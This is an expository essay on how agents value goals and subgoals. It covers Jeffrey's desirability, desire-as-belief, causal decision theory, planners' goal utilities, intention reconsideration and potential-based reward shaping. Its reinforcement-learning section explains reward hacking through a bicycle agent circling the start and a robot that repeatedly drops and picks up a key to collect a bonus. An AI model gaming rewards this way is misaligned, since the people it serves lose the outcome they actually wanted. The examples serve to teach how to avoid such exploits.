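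Take the robot again, and suppose that without the key it delivers the medicine exactly when the cupboard is open, which has a probability of 0.2. With the key it has a 0.9 chance either way. Its odds of fetching the key are even, whatever the state of the cupboard. On Jeffrey's scale, fetching the key is worth +30 whether the cupboard is open or locked, while leaving the key is worth +50 if the cupboard is open and −50 if it is locked. Now a nurse says that someone probably left the cupboard open, and the probability rises to 0.85. The correction is k = 0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × (−10) = 32.5, and the new figures are:

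- fetch the key: 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 30 − 32.5 = −2.5
- leave the key: 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × (−50) − 32.5 = +2.5

| Proposition | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|
| The cupboard is open | +40 | +7.5 |
| The cupboard is locked | −10 | −42.5 |
| The robot fetches the key | +30 | −2.5 |
| The robot leaves the key | −30 | +2.5 |

The robot should now leave the key, by a margin of 5, which matches the expected-utility calculation. The nurse's remark changed only how likely the cupboard is to be open or locked, so an open cupboard is still worth 50 more than a locked one. The key's conditional desirability is also still −10 if the cupboard is open and +40 if it is locked. The robot's overall attitude to the key is the average of these two numbers, weighted by their probabilities, so the remark changed it.

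*Supposition and Choice* uses Jeffrey's terms for the two ways in which a desirability can change. A "doxastic" change comes from the agent's beliefs, and a "valuational" change comes from its underlying values. Bradley's more general rule covers both:

Des\*(X) = Σ [Des(X and Aᵢ) + Des\*(Aᵢ) − Des(Aᵢ)] × P\*(Aᵢ | X)

If a technician halves the value of delivery, the Aᵢ are delivery and failure, and the robot's beliefs don't change. With the tautology reset to zero, the rule assigns +12.5 to fetching the key and −12.5 to leaving it. The difference of 25 is what the key was worth when delivery was worth 50. The rule therefore propagates the change from a parent goal to its subgoal, but it doesn't determine whether the technician was right to change the value. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* describes this general rule as the only one of its three models in which an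 agent's fundamental desires can change.

The rules assume that conditional attitudes stay the same, which is sometimes false. Someone who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it will probably change more attitudes than the information alone justifies. Acts cause a subtler problem. Learning that the bus is likely to be late changes what I should expect if I take it, but it also makes me less likely to take it.

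Bradley's longest example combines several revisions. Some friends invite Bradley to the seaside, but they are keen sailors, and Bradley would rather stay at home than go sailing. Then the radio reports that the waves are too high to launch boats, so going looks attractive. But the friends have probably heard the same report and changed their plans, and being at the seaside alone would be the worst outcome, so Bradley stays at home. Bradley cannot work out what the friends will do from a formula, and presents the rules as aids to judgement rather than a substitute for it.

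In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic, omits an important way in which preferences change, and ignores useful information about which alternatives are similar and which the agent cannot compare. The first objection is serious for a robot because thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in over a billion ways, and the robot would need a probability and a desirability for each combination or a compact way of computing them.

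### Whether a goal keeps its desirability after it comes true

If the nurse had made the robot certain that the cupboard was open, the desirability of its being open would have fallen to 0. Any proposition that becomes certain is no longer news, so it has the same desirability as a tautology. Bolker and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn put a puzzle about this to Jeffrey. An agent that has decided on the best act, and is sure it will carry it out, should be indifferent between that act and a tautology, so it might seem to have lost its reason to act.

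Bradley replies that the puzzle rests on confusing the agent's state of mind before deciding with its state afterwards. As the robot becomes more confident that it will fetch the key, the desirability of fetching falls towards 0 and that of leaving falls further below 0, but the gap between them stays at 60. When the probability of fetching reaches 1, the robot has no alternative left to compare and is already acting on its decision.

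Invariance is the assumption that A's desirability stays the same when the agent learns that A is true. The philosopher David Lewis used it to argue against "desire-as-belief", the proposal that a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as it believes that A would be good. If the proposal were correct, an agent could store each desirability as the probability of a statement about value and revise it like any other belief.

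Let G stand for "A would be good", and let desirabilities run from 0 to 1. Desire-as-belief then requires the desirability of A to equal P(G) before the agent learns A and P(G | A) afterwards. By invariance, the two desirabilities are equal. So P(G) = P(G | A), which means that the truth of A is no evidence about whether A is good.

Ordinary learning can break that equality. Suppose A and G are independent, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, so "A or G" has a probability of 0.8. The agent then learns that at least one of them is true, but not which. The probability of G rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The probability of G given A is still 0.6, because A already implies "A or G". An agent that satisfied desire-as-belief before learning this violates it afterwards, although it updated its beliefs correctly. Lewis concluded that desire-as-belief is false.

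Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject Invariance instead. If B becomes certain, the desirability axiom forces its desirability to equal the tautology's, which they hold constant. They find this natural because people who are almost sure of surviving the day are not thrilled to hear that they will, though they would be devastated to hear that they won't. Nor would anyone pay to bring about something that has already happened.

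Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a fully specific possibility includes the facts about what is good in it, so learning that it is actual should not change its value. In his example, a world in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever would count as good, whatever we believe about pain in our own world. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a possibility would have to include a statement about its own goodness, and that a believer in desire-as-belief need not accept statements of that kind. They cite the model in *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2008), which pairs each set of ordinary facts with a set of facts about their value and does not evaluate the value facts themselves.

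Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, considers the dispute over Invariance to be about scaling. Imagine two equally likely worlds, one worth +1 and the other −1, so that the tautology is at 0. The agent learns that it is in the worse one. If the values of the worlds stay fixed, that world is still worth −1 and the tautology has fallen to −1 as well. If the tautology stays at 0, the world's value must move up to 0. Both descriptions are legitimate, but nobody can keep both the world values and the zero fixed, and Schwarz compares arguing over them to arguing over Celsius and Fahrenheit. (*Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, which argues against Invariance, acknowledges that Jeffrey and Joyce both accepted a thesis that implies it.)

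Schwarz is right about Invariance, and Bradley and Stefánsson partly agree, since they too say that the ranking of worlds does not change. But the choice of scale matters for desire-as-belief, because it equates desirability with a probability, which cannot be rescaled at will. Lewis's argument succeeds if the scale is fixed, because Invariance then holds. If the scale changes with new information, the argument fails, but desire-as-belief has a strange consequence. Suppose the tautology's desirability is 0.5 and the robot is 90 per cent confident that delivery would be good. When it learns that the delivery has taken place, its confidence that the delivery is good would have to drop to 50 per cent, although it has learned nothing about the patient's needs.

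One way out is to let the content of "A would be good" vary with the agent's state of mind. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) calls this the indexicality loophole. Statements about value would then no longer express ordinary facts for the robot to discover.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simplest form of desire-as-belief for another reason. In their example, two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. On that view, if your confidence about Ann is 0.95, your confidence about saving both would have to be about 1.9, but no probability can exceed 1. An earlier draft, *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), explains that "twice as desirable" here means that saving Ann for certain is exactly as attractive as an even chance of saving both or neither.

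The example shows that a degree of belief in goodness cannot also express how much good something would do. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, instead recommends equating desirability with expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. If the robot assigns equal probability to delivery being worth 60 or 140 to the ward, it should value delivery at 100.

Scaling also matters for stored values. Before the nurse spoke, the robot valued fetching the key at +30. Afterwards, it values leaving the key at +2.5. A robot that kept the old number for fetching and computed a new one for leaving would compare 30 with 2.5 and fetch a key it should leave. Adding the correction of 32.5 back to the new figures gives 30 for fetching and 35 for leaving, both on the original scale. A design can use either convention, but it has to convert its stored numbers whenever the zero moves.

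### Good news and useful means

The most serious objection to Jeffrey's theory is that an act can be good news without helping to cause a good outcome. An act that reveals something about the agent can be a sign of a goal without helping to cause it, like the flashing monitor.

Suppose a software fault makes some hospital robots unreliable and also makes them neglect their trays. A sound robot has a 0.8 chance of delivering the medicine, and a faulty one has a 0.2 chance. Half of all robots tidy their trays. Of those that do, 90 per cent are sound, compared with 40 per cent of those that don't. Tidying has no effect on deliveries and uses up 5 units of utility. A robot that doesn't know whether it is faulty would get these figures from Jeffrey's formula, with delivery worth 100:

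- tidy the tray: 100 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) − 5 = 69
- leave it: 100 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 44

The formula favours tidying by 25, although tidying achieves nothing.

Causal decision theorists reply that the agent should ask what would happen if it performed the act. Bradley, following Joyce, separates two kinds of supposition. Supposing that it did in fact rain yesterday, I keep as many of my beliefs as I can, including my memory of a walk in the park. Supposing that it had rained, contrary to fact, I may give up the walk and keep my beliefs about how rain affects my plans. Conditional probability fits only the supposition that something is in fact true. Schwarz writes the causal measure, called choiceworthiness, as:

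Cho(A) = Σ V(w) × P(w // A)

V(w) is the value of a complete world w, and P(w // A) is the probability that w would come about if the agent did A. Tidying a tray would not repair a faulty robot, so the robot has a 0.65 chance of being sound whatever it does. It will deliver the medicine with probability 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59. Tidying therefore scores 54 and leaving the tray scores 59.

If the designer programmed every robot to tidy its tray, the overall delivery rate would stay at 59 per cent and each robot would lose 5 units of utility. For someone building agents, that is a strong reason to prefer the causal reading, although a defender of the evidential reading could point out that robots that tidy deliver more often, 74 per cent of the time against 44. The two readings agree if the robot can test itself for the fault. On both, a robot that knows it is sound gets 75 for tidying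 and 80 for leaving the tray, and one that knows it is faulty gets 15 for tidying and 20 for leaving it.

The causal reading can keep Jeffrey's propositions. Both readings start from the same values for complete worlds, and *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley, 2015) develops a causal decision theory from the work of Jeffrey, Bolker and Joyce. The two readings agree about the key because fetching it causes more deliveries.

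The causal reading requires the agent to know which facts its acts can influence. If the robot mistakenly assumed that delivery had its overall probability of 0.55 whatever it did, fetching the key would score 0.55 × 90 + 0.45 × (−10) = 45 and leaving it would score 55. The robot would then leave the key behind and deliver the medicine only one time in five.

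## The view that goals carry values and commitments

Jeffrey's theory gives every proposition a desirability, but research on AI planning began with only a list of goals and no numbers. A classical planner takes descriptions of the present situation and the goal, along with a set of possible actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. A sequence succeeds if it reaches the goal and fails otherwise. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, surveyed three planning conferences of the 1990s and found that 55 of the 67 papers they could classify defined success this way.

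Goals make plans easier to find. If the goal is "the medicine is on the ward", the planner can look for actions with that effect, then for actions that make those possible, and so on back to the key. With only a utility function over complete outcomes, it might have to build whole plans and compare them one by one. But an all-or-nothing goal gives the planner no reason to prefer one successful plan to another. Ranking plans by their probability of success solves only part of the problem. Haddawy and Hanks showed that maximizing this probability is the same as maximizing expected utility only if there are just two levels of utility, one for success and one for failure. The hospital robot has more than two, because fetching the key lowers utility by 10. If delivery adds only 10, a planner that maximizes the probability of success will still fetch the key, because doing so raises that probability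 from 0.2 to 0.9, even though fetching the key has an expected utility of −1 and going straight to the cupboard has an expected utility of 2.

### Goals as preferences, other things equal

Before assigning numbers to goals, a designer has to say what having a goal implies about an agent's preferences. It can't mean that the agent prefers every outcome in which the goal is achieved to every outcome in which it isn't. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) gives the example of a hungry monkey that wants bananas but may prefer getting none to getting a few bad ones after a long wait. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves that, for an agent with several goals, this reading leaves only three grades of outcome, in which the agent achieves all its goals, some of them or none, so a robot with ten deliveries to make would have no preference between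 making nine of them and making one.

Wellman and Doyle instead compare outcomes that are alike in every other respect. G is a goal if the agent never prefers an outcome without G to the matching outcome with G. It is a strict goal if the agent also prefers the outcome with G in at least one such pair. Delivery is a strict goal for the robot, because it is worth 100 whether or not the robot has made the detour. Holding the key is not a strict goal, because the robot has no preference about the key once the delivery, the time and the battery charge are fixed. Like conditional desirability, the definition identifies final goals, and the value of means must still be worked out from probabilities. Wellman and Doyle point out that achieving even a strict goal can lower expected utility, because of what tends to come with it.

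Whether something counts as a goal can depend on which features the designer lists as the "other things" to be held equal. Suppose someone prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If the list contains "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain" as separate features, neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because the preference reverses with the weather. If the designer replaces "out in the rain" with two combined features, "raincoat on and not in the rain" and "raincoat off and not in the rain", wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. Putting on a raincoat indoors now changes the combined features too, so other things are equal only when the person is in the rain. Wellman and Doyle suggest several repairs, such as making wearing a raincoat a goal only when it rains, or replacing it with the more basic goal of staying dry.

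The definition also shows that a planner can go wrong when it splits a goal into parts. Planners routinely turn "achieve p and q" into the subgoals p and q. Doyle and colleagues describe an agent that most prefers having both, then neither, then p alone, then q alone. "Both" is a goal for this agent, but p is not, because without q the agent would rather not have p. Two drugs that help a patient together but do harm separately would fit this pattern. If the robot treated delivering each drug as a separate goal, it would count delivering the first as progress even if the second was out of stock. Splitting "p or q" can fail similarly, since one option may have a harmful side effect.

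Even a sound list of goals leaves many choices open. It ranks one outcome above another only if the first achieves every goal that the second does and the two are otherwise alike. If a robot can make only one of two deliveries, the list doesn't determine which one it should make, so the designer has to specify how much each goal matters.

### A utility function built from goals

Haddawy and Hanks keep the goals and give each a weight. In its simplest form, their utility function is:

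U(c) = k₁U₁(c) + … + kₙUₙ(c) + kᵣUᵣ(c)

Here c is a "chronicle", one complete course of events that a plan might produce. Uᵢ(c) measures how fully goal i is achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Uᵣ(c) measures how well the plan conserves time, fuel and other resources. The weights k add up to 1. The formula resembles Yudkowsky's weighted sum of final goals but adds a separate term for resources.

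For the robot, delivery has a weight of 100/110 and avoiding the detour has a weight of 10/110. The four outcomes then have utilities of 1, 0.91, 0.09 and 0, rescaled from the original 100, 90, 0 and −10. Because delivery has ten times the weight of avoiding the detour, the detour is worthwhile if it raises the chance of delivery by more than 10 percentage points.

Because each Uᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1, a goal can be partly satisfied. Delivering three tons of rock to a depot can count for more than delivering two, and delivering less than two can count for nothing. Value can also depend on delivery time. Haddawy and Hanks describe a warehouse that can take up to ten tons of tomatoes an hour from 8 a.m. Tomatoes that arrive by noon have full value, which declines steadily through the afternoon and evening until they are worthless after midnight. If the morning and the rest of the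 day count equally, a full load at any of the five hourly points from 8 a.m. to noon has a weight of 0.1. The weight is 12/156, or about 0.077, at 1 p.m. and 5/156, or about 0.032, at 8 p.m.

A deadline can change what a subgoal is worth. Suppose the ward wants the medicine by noon, and its value falls steadily from 100 at noon to 0 at one o'clock. If the robot goes straight to the cupboard, it will be on time. If fetching the key delays it until 12.15, delivery is worth 75, and fetching the key has an expected utility of 0.9 × 75 − 10 = 57.5. The key is then worth 37.5 instead of 60. If the robot would arrive at 12.45, fetching the key has an expected utility of only 12.5, so it should try the cupboard without the key.

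The separate terms also let a planner reject plans before completing them. Haddawy and Hanks's planner PYRRHUS calculates the highest score an unfinished plan could get on each goal and on resources, then combines these limits. No plan that includes the detour can score more than 90 on the robot's original scale. Once the robot has found a plan with an expected utility of 92, it can drop every plan that starts with the detour without working out the remaining steps.

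### When goal values may be added

Like Yudkowsky's weighted sum, Haddawy and Hanks's works only if the values of the goals are independent of one another. There is a simple test for two deliveries, A and B. Offer the ward a choice between two gambles:

- an even chance of getting only A or only B
- an even chance of getting both or neither

In both gambles, each delivery has a 0.5 chance of arriving, so the ward will be indifferent if the values add up. It will prefer the second gamble if A and B are drugs that work only together, and the first if either drug would be enough.

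When the test fails, the designer has two options. If the agent's attitude to gambles on each goal is the same however far it achieves the other, Haddawy and Hanks's more general formula applies. For two goals, leaving resources aside, it comes to:

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂) × U₁ × U₂

If either of two drugs would provide most of the benefit on its own, each might have a weight of 0.8. Delivering both then has a utility of 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1, where the 0.6 corrects for the overlap in their benefits. When goals depend more heavily on each other, Haddawy and Hanks combine them into one, such as "have the truck fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m."

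The values of two goals can be additive even when achieving one makes the other harder to achieve. If the only road to a depot is muddy, a driver may be unable to have the truck both at the depot and clean. The mud lowers the probability of achieving both goals, but the driver may still value a clean truck equally wherever it is.

A subgoal fails the requirement differently, because its value is already part of another goal's value. In *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith describe a software assistant that chooses a set of goals partly by adding up their weights. Its user wants to attend a conference but lacks the money, so the assistant also takes on the goal of applying for a travel grant. If the grant application had its own weight, part of the conference's value would be counted twice.

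The technician's bonus of 30 for holding the key was the same kind of mistake. The key's derived value already includes everything the key does for the delivery, and the bonus makes the robot fetch the key even when that value is −5. By Wellman and Doyle's definition, the key is not a strict goal, so its weight in the sum should be zero.

### Too many plans to compare

An agent with many goals will have many plans, and the philosopher John Pollock argued that it can't choose among them by comparing their expected utilities one at a time. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, gives the example of a driver who has to collect a ton of gold and a ton of lead from the same place. The truck can carry both, but the weight might damage its springs. Suppose the gold is worth 60, the lead 40 and each trip costs 10, while carrying both at once adds an expected 25 in damage:

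| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Both on one trip | 65 |
| Gold only | 50 |
| Lead only | 30 |
| Gold on one trip, lead on another | 80 |

A plan to take both at once is better than either smaller plan alone, yet the driver should adopt the two smaller plans together. The driver would see this by evaluating the pair as a single plan, but an agent can't evaluate every such combination. Pollock thinks an agent in a complex environment could realistically have 300 small plans. Since each can be included or left out, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is roughly a trillion times the estimated number of particles in the universe. Planning for every possible state of the world is no easier, since 300 yes-or-no facts produce the same number of states.

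Pollock's agent makes small plans for separate goals and merges those it adopts into a "master plan". It should adopt a new plan if doing so makes the master plan better. To avoid evaluating the whole master plan each time, it assumes that its plans are independent and adds up their values. When it finds that some plans interfere with each other, it evaluates those together and adds their combined value to the values of the rest. One plan may make another less likely to succeed, or change what its goal is worth. For example, eating a dill pickle first spoils vanilla ice cream. Two plans may also share a step and so take less to carry out together than separately.

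Sometimes the agent has to make several changes at once. If the driver has already decided to take both loads on one trip, switching to the gold alone lowers the total from 65 to 50, and switching to the lead alone lowers it to 30. The total rises only if the driver adopts both separate trips, so an agent that tested one new plan at a time would never find the improvement.

The proposal replaces an impossible calculation with a search for interference among plans, which may still be long. Among 300 plans there are 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million groups of three. Pollock hoped to prove that the method always reaches the right value in the end, but such a proof would not help an agent that has to act before then. The method's success depends on most plans being independent and on the agent having some idea where to look for exceptions.

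Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* applies the same approach to the values of goals. An agent could not store a complete ranking of everything it might want. If it cares about 150 simple features, each present or absent, the ranking would again need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries. If it stores numbers instead, it can add them and needs only about 300 entries. It needs a separate entry for a combination only when the sum would be wrong, as with the pickle and the ice cream.

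Stored combinations can overlap, so the agent has to avoid counting the shared part twice. Suppose the robot has stored a value of 100 for delivery, 105 for delivery with a signature and 120 for delivery with the medicine kept cold. For a cold delivery with a signature, adding the last two would give 225. Pollock's rule subtracts the value of the part they have in common:

V = 105 + 120 − 100 = 125

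The rule relies on what a feature P adds to a situation C, which Pollock writes as V(P/C). This is Bradley's conditional desirability with the zero at a tautology. Values of this kind can always be added in sequence, even when the features are not independent:

V(A and B and C) = V(A) + V(B/A) + V(C/A and B)

If a patient needs one dose and the robot brings two, the first is worth 100 and the second, given the first, is worth 0, so the total is correctly 100.

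In Pollock's account of people, stored values can be corrected. Someone may say for years that they like foreign travel while disliking almost every moment of their trips. Pollock holds that this person should revise the stored liking, because it is a prediction of how much they will like their situation when they travel.

### Gains that depend on earlier subgoals

In April 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented ValuePlanner, a simulated household agent that uses values that depend on earlier steps, in *Bridging Values and Behavior*. The agent has weights for seven values, such as achievement, pleasure and looking after the home, and must find its own tasks to serve them. A language model proposes a list of subgoals, then criticizes and revises it over several rounds. A classical planner then finds the actions for each subgoal or shows that there are none.

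The total score for a course of action is:

ΔV = Σ w · ΔVₜ(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ₋₁)

For each step t, ΔVₜ lists the gain on each of the seven values, and w contains the agent's weights. The gain depends on the action aₜ, the current state sₜ and the history hₜ₋₁ of what the agent has already done. Reading a book in a dark room adds nothing until the agent turns on the light. Cleaning a table adds less if the agent has just cleaned it, but cleaning a second table still adds value. An agent that gave each subgoal a fixed value could keep cleaning the same table forever.

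Zhang and colleagues tested the agent in ten scenarios, combining five sets of weights with two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. ValuePlanner scored 17.08 on average, compared with 11.91 for the best of four other designs, and used about 16 kinds of action, compared with fewer than 11. Another language model assigned the scores, and its judgements agreed well with those of 13 people in a study. But ValuePlanner's behaviour did not reflect its weights more closely than that of the other agents.

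After completing each subgoal, ValuePlanner re-examines the remaining ones, for instance to combine two errands at the fridge, which is a form of change propagation. Re-examining the list this often did not raise the agent's score on the main measure of value, which was 17.08 with re-examination and 18.30 without it. The scores varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. A smaller share of actions failed with re-examination, 2.97 per cent against 5.13. Zhang and colleagues argue that it makes the plans more coherent and saves unnecessary walking.

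### Commitment and when to reconsider

Reconsidering takes time, and an agent that reconsiders constantly may never finish anything. In 1988 the philosopher Michael Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design in which adopted plans limit what the agent thinks about. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* explains that the agent has intentions, which are commitments to act, as well as beliefs and desires. A filter removes any option that is incompatible with these intentions before the agent starts to deliberate. For example, someone who has bought tickets for a musical in New York doesn't keep comparing it with other events that evening.

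The filter needs an exception for unusually good opportunities. If a favourite singer announces a concert in Washington for the same evening, a "filter override" lets the person consider going, though they may still decide to go to New York. The override is useful only if it takes much less effort than deliberating every time, so it will sometimes be wrong.

Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested the design in Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. Their override compares only points, and reopens the question if a new hole is worth more than the current one by some margin v. When the agent deliberates, it can also take distance into account:

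value of a hole = points / (distance to the hole + 2 × distance from the hole to each tile needed)

Suppose the agent is heading for a 5-point hole 2 steps away, with a tile 1 step from the hole. The hole's value is 5 / (2 + 2) = 1.25. A 9-point hole then appears 10 steps away, with its nearest tile 4 steps from the hole. If v is 3, the override makes the agent consider the new hole, but its value is only 9 / (10 + 8) = 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan. If a 4-point hole appears instead, 1 step away with a tile 1 step beyond it, its value is 4 / (1 + 2) = 1.33. The agent should switch to this hole but never considers it.

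Points are specific to Tileworld, so an obvious generalization is to reopen the question whenever the new option's desirability exceeds the current one's by some threshold. Cariani objects that this largely defeats the purpose of the override. Working out and comparing desirabilities is what the agent does when it deliberates, so the test would cost almost as much as the deliberation it is meant to avoid. (There is also a smaller problem, which is easy to fix: the designer has to set the threshold to suit the agent's utility scale.)

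Cariani's alternative uses "known determinants", the factors determining desirability that the agent can check with almost no effort, such as points or distance. The agent reconsiders if the new option is better on at least one of them by more than that factor's threshold. For example, a hospital robot could react to an order marked "urgent" without first calculating the expected utility of changing course.

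The objection is strongest if the agent has to compute desirability afresh. An agent with a store of values like Pollock's could compare two stored numbers with little computation, though they might be out of date. Cariani's rule can also miss good options, since an option slightly better in five respects may not pass the threshold in any of them. It will make the agent reconsider when an option is much closer but nearly worthless, though this only wastes some time. Cariani calls for simulations to compare the rule with its rivals but does not report any.

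Thangarajah and colleagues list other reasons for an agent to stay committed to a goal, including how many other goals depend on it, what the agent would lose by abandoning it and how much effort the agent has already put in. An agent that maximizes expected utility should not count past effort as a reason in itself, but past effort often means that less remains to be done. Suppose fetching the key takes 10 units, and the robot has used 8 of them when it learns that the cupboard is probably open. The key still raises the chance of delivery by 0.05, which is worth 5, and getting it now takes only 2 more units. Fetching the key was worth −5 at the start, but finishing the job is worth +3, so the robot should carry on even without a bonus for commitment.

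### Goals that lapse and return

An agent that gives up a goal may want to pursue it again later. Khan and Lespérance, in *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, describe an agent that keeps all its goals in a list ordered by priority, even when it can't pursue them all. It goes down the list and activates each goal that is possible and consistent with the goals it has already activated. The others stay on the list but are inactive.

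Their example is an agent that wants, in order of priority, always to be rich, to get a PhD and always to be happy. It believes that a PhD is incompatible with either of the other two. It therefore pursues wealth and happiness, and the PhD is inactive. Then the agent goes bankrupt. Being rich all the time is now impossible, so the PhD becomes active and happiness becomes inactive, although nothing has happened to make happiness less attainable. No one had to give the agent the goal of a PhD again. (The order is strict, so no amount of a lower goal can outweigh a higher one, which raises a separate question about whether a single utility scale can represent it.)

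The agent adds each subgoal to the same list, joined to its parent goal. If it decides to work hard in order to be rich, it adds "be rich and work hard". If it then decides to stay energetic in order to work hard, it adds "be rich, work hard and be energetic". When the agent drops the goal of working hard, it removes every entry that includes that goal, so it also drops staying energetic but keeps the goal of being rich. If being rich becomes impossible, both longer entries do too, so the agent stops working hard for that purpose.

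Khan and Lespérance compare the active goals to intentions with an automatic filter override, because the agent revises its choice after every event and always switches when a higher-priority goal becomes available. They acknowledge that this is an idealization, and that real agents have to balance making the best choice against sticking with an earlier one. For example, if a hospital robot ranks emergency calls above deliveries, and the ward makes and cancels an emergency call every few minutes, the robot will turn round each time because the model includes no penalty for switching.

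## The view that subgoals can be given rewards of their own

A planner that knows what the key leads to can calculate the key's value. A reinforcement learning agent often starts without that knowledge and must learn by trial and error which states lead to reward. Many designers speed up this search by rewarding the agent for reaching subgoals, as the technician did with the bonus for holding the key. Some of these rewards change what the agent ends up doing, while others only help it learn sooner.

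### How value passes back from a reward

The value of an intermediate state comes from the states that can follow it. If V\*(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s under the best policy, then:

V\*(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V\*(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation. The sum runs over the states s′ that action a might lead to, R is the reward for that step, γ is the discount factor, and "max" means the value for the best action is used. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, calls the sum, usually written Q\*(s, a), the "backed-up value" of the action. The equation only has to cover one step because V\*(s′) already includes all later rewards.

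Suppose the robot is carrying the medicine and is four moves from the ward, that no move can fail, and that γ is 0.9. The last move earns 100. Then the ward cuts the reward to 50, and the robot recomputes every state once per round, using the numbers from the round before:

| | Four moves away | Three | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 72.9 | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| After one round | 72.9 | 81 | 90 | 50 |
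| After two rounds | 72.9 | 81 | 45 | 50 |
| After three rounds | 72.9 | 40.5 | 45 | 50 |
| After four rounds | 36.5 | 40.5 | 45 | 50 |

The change spreads by one state per round, so until the fourth round, a robot at the far end would turn down another job worth 60 for a trip that is now worth 36.5.

An agent that doesn't know its surroundings is slower still, because it can update a state's value only after visiting that state. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024) applied several learning methods to the same random walk through four rooms, which ended at a goal with a reward of 1. The simplest method changed the value of only the last action before the goal.

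### The bicycle that went in circles

An agent has to reach a reward before it can pass any value back. If delivering the medicine takes ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, a robot that moves at random will succeed about once in a million tries. A shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate progress, gives the robot something to learn from before it first succeeds.

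Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it was rewarded for part of each circle and not punished for the rest.

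Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the mistake with a row of four positions. Each move costs 1, and moving from the last position to the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and without discounting it can collect unlimited reward this way.

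A plain bonus for the key fails in the same way. Suppose the robot gets 10 each time it picks up the key, and γ is 0.9. If it drops the key and picks it up again every two steps, its discounted return is 10 + 8.1 + 6.6 + … = 52.6. If it keeps the key instead, it has a 0.9 chance of earning 100 for delivering the medicine. With delivery eight steps after the pickup, its expected return is 10 + 0.9 × 100 × 0.9⁸ = 48.7, so it does better by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. With delivery seven steps after the pickup, the expected return would be 53.0, and the robot would deliver the medicine.

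### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that doesn't have this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward to every step:

F(s, a, s′) = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it moves to one with a lower potential. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still add 3 to the reward for each step forward, but they also subtract 3 from the reward for each step back. A round trip therefore reduces the agent's total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

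The theorem states that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. The proof starts from the Bellman equation for actions:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R + γ × maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and take it away again:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × maxₐ′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

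The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, R + F, so the line is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Since the equation has only one solution, Q\* − Φ gives the correct action values for that task. In each state, the value of every action falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Klassen adds that the same subtraction works for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

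Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. Without discounting, a potential-based reward adds up to the same total along every route between two states, because the total depends only on the potentials at the two ends. Conversely, if all routes between any two states give the same total, the designer can pick a starting point and define Φ(s) as the total from there to s, which makes the reward potential-based. A reward of any other form must therefore give different totals for some two routes between the same states, say 5 for the first and 2 for the second. In an environment where the second route is really better by 1, the agent will choose the first. A designer who knows the environment may be able to rule out such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe.

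Suppose the robot's holding the key has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. The robot receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for picking up the key. If it drops the key one step later, it receives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which is worth −9 at the time of the pickup, so the total is zero. If it carries the key for longer, it receives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for each step it carries the key, and the discounted total is still zero when it drops the key or makes the delivery.

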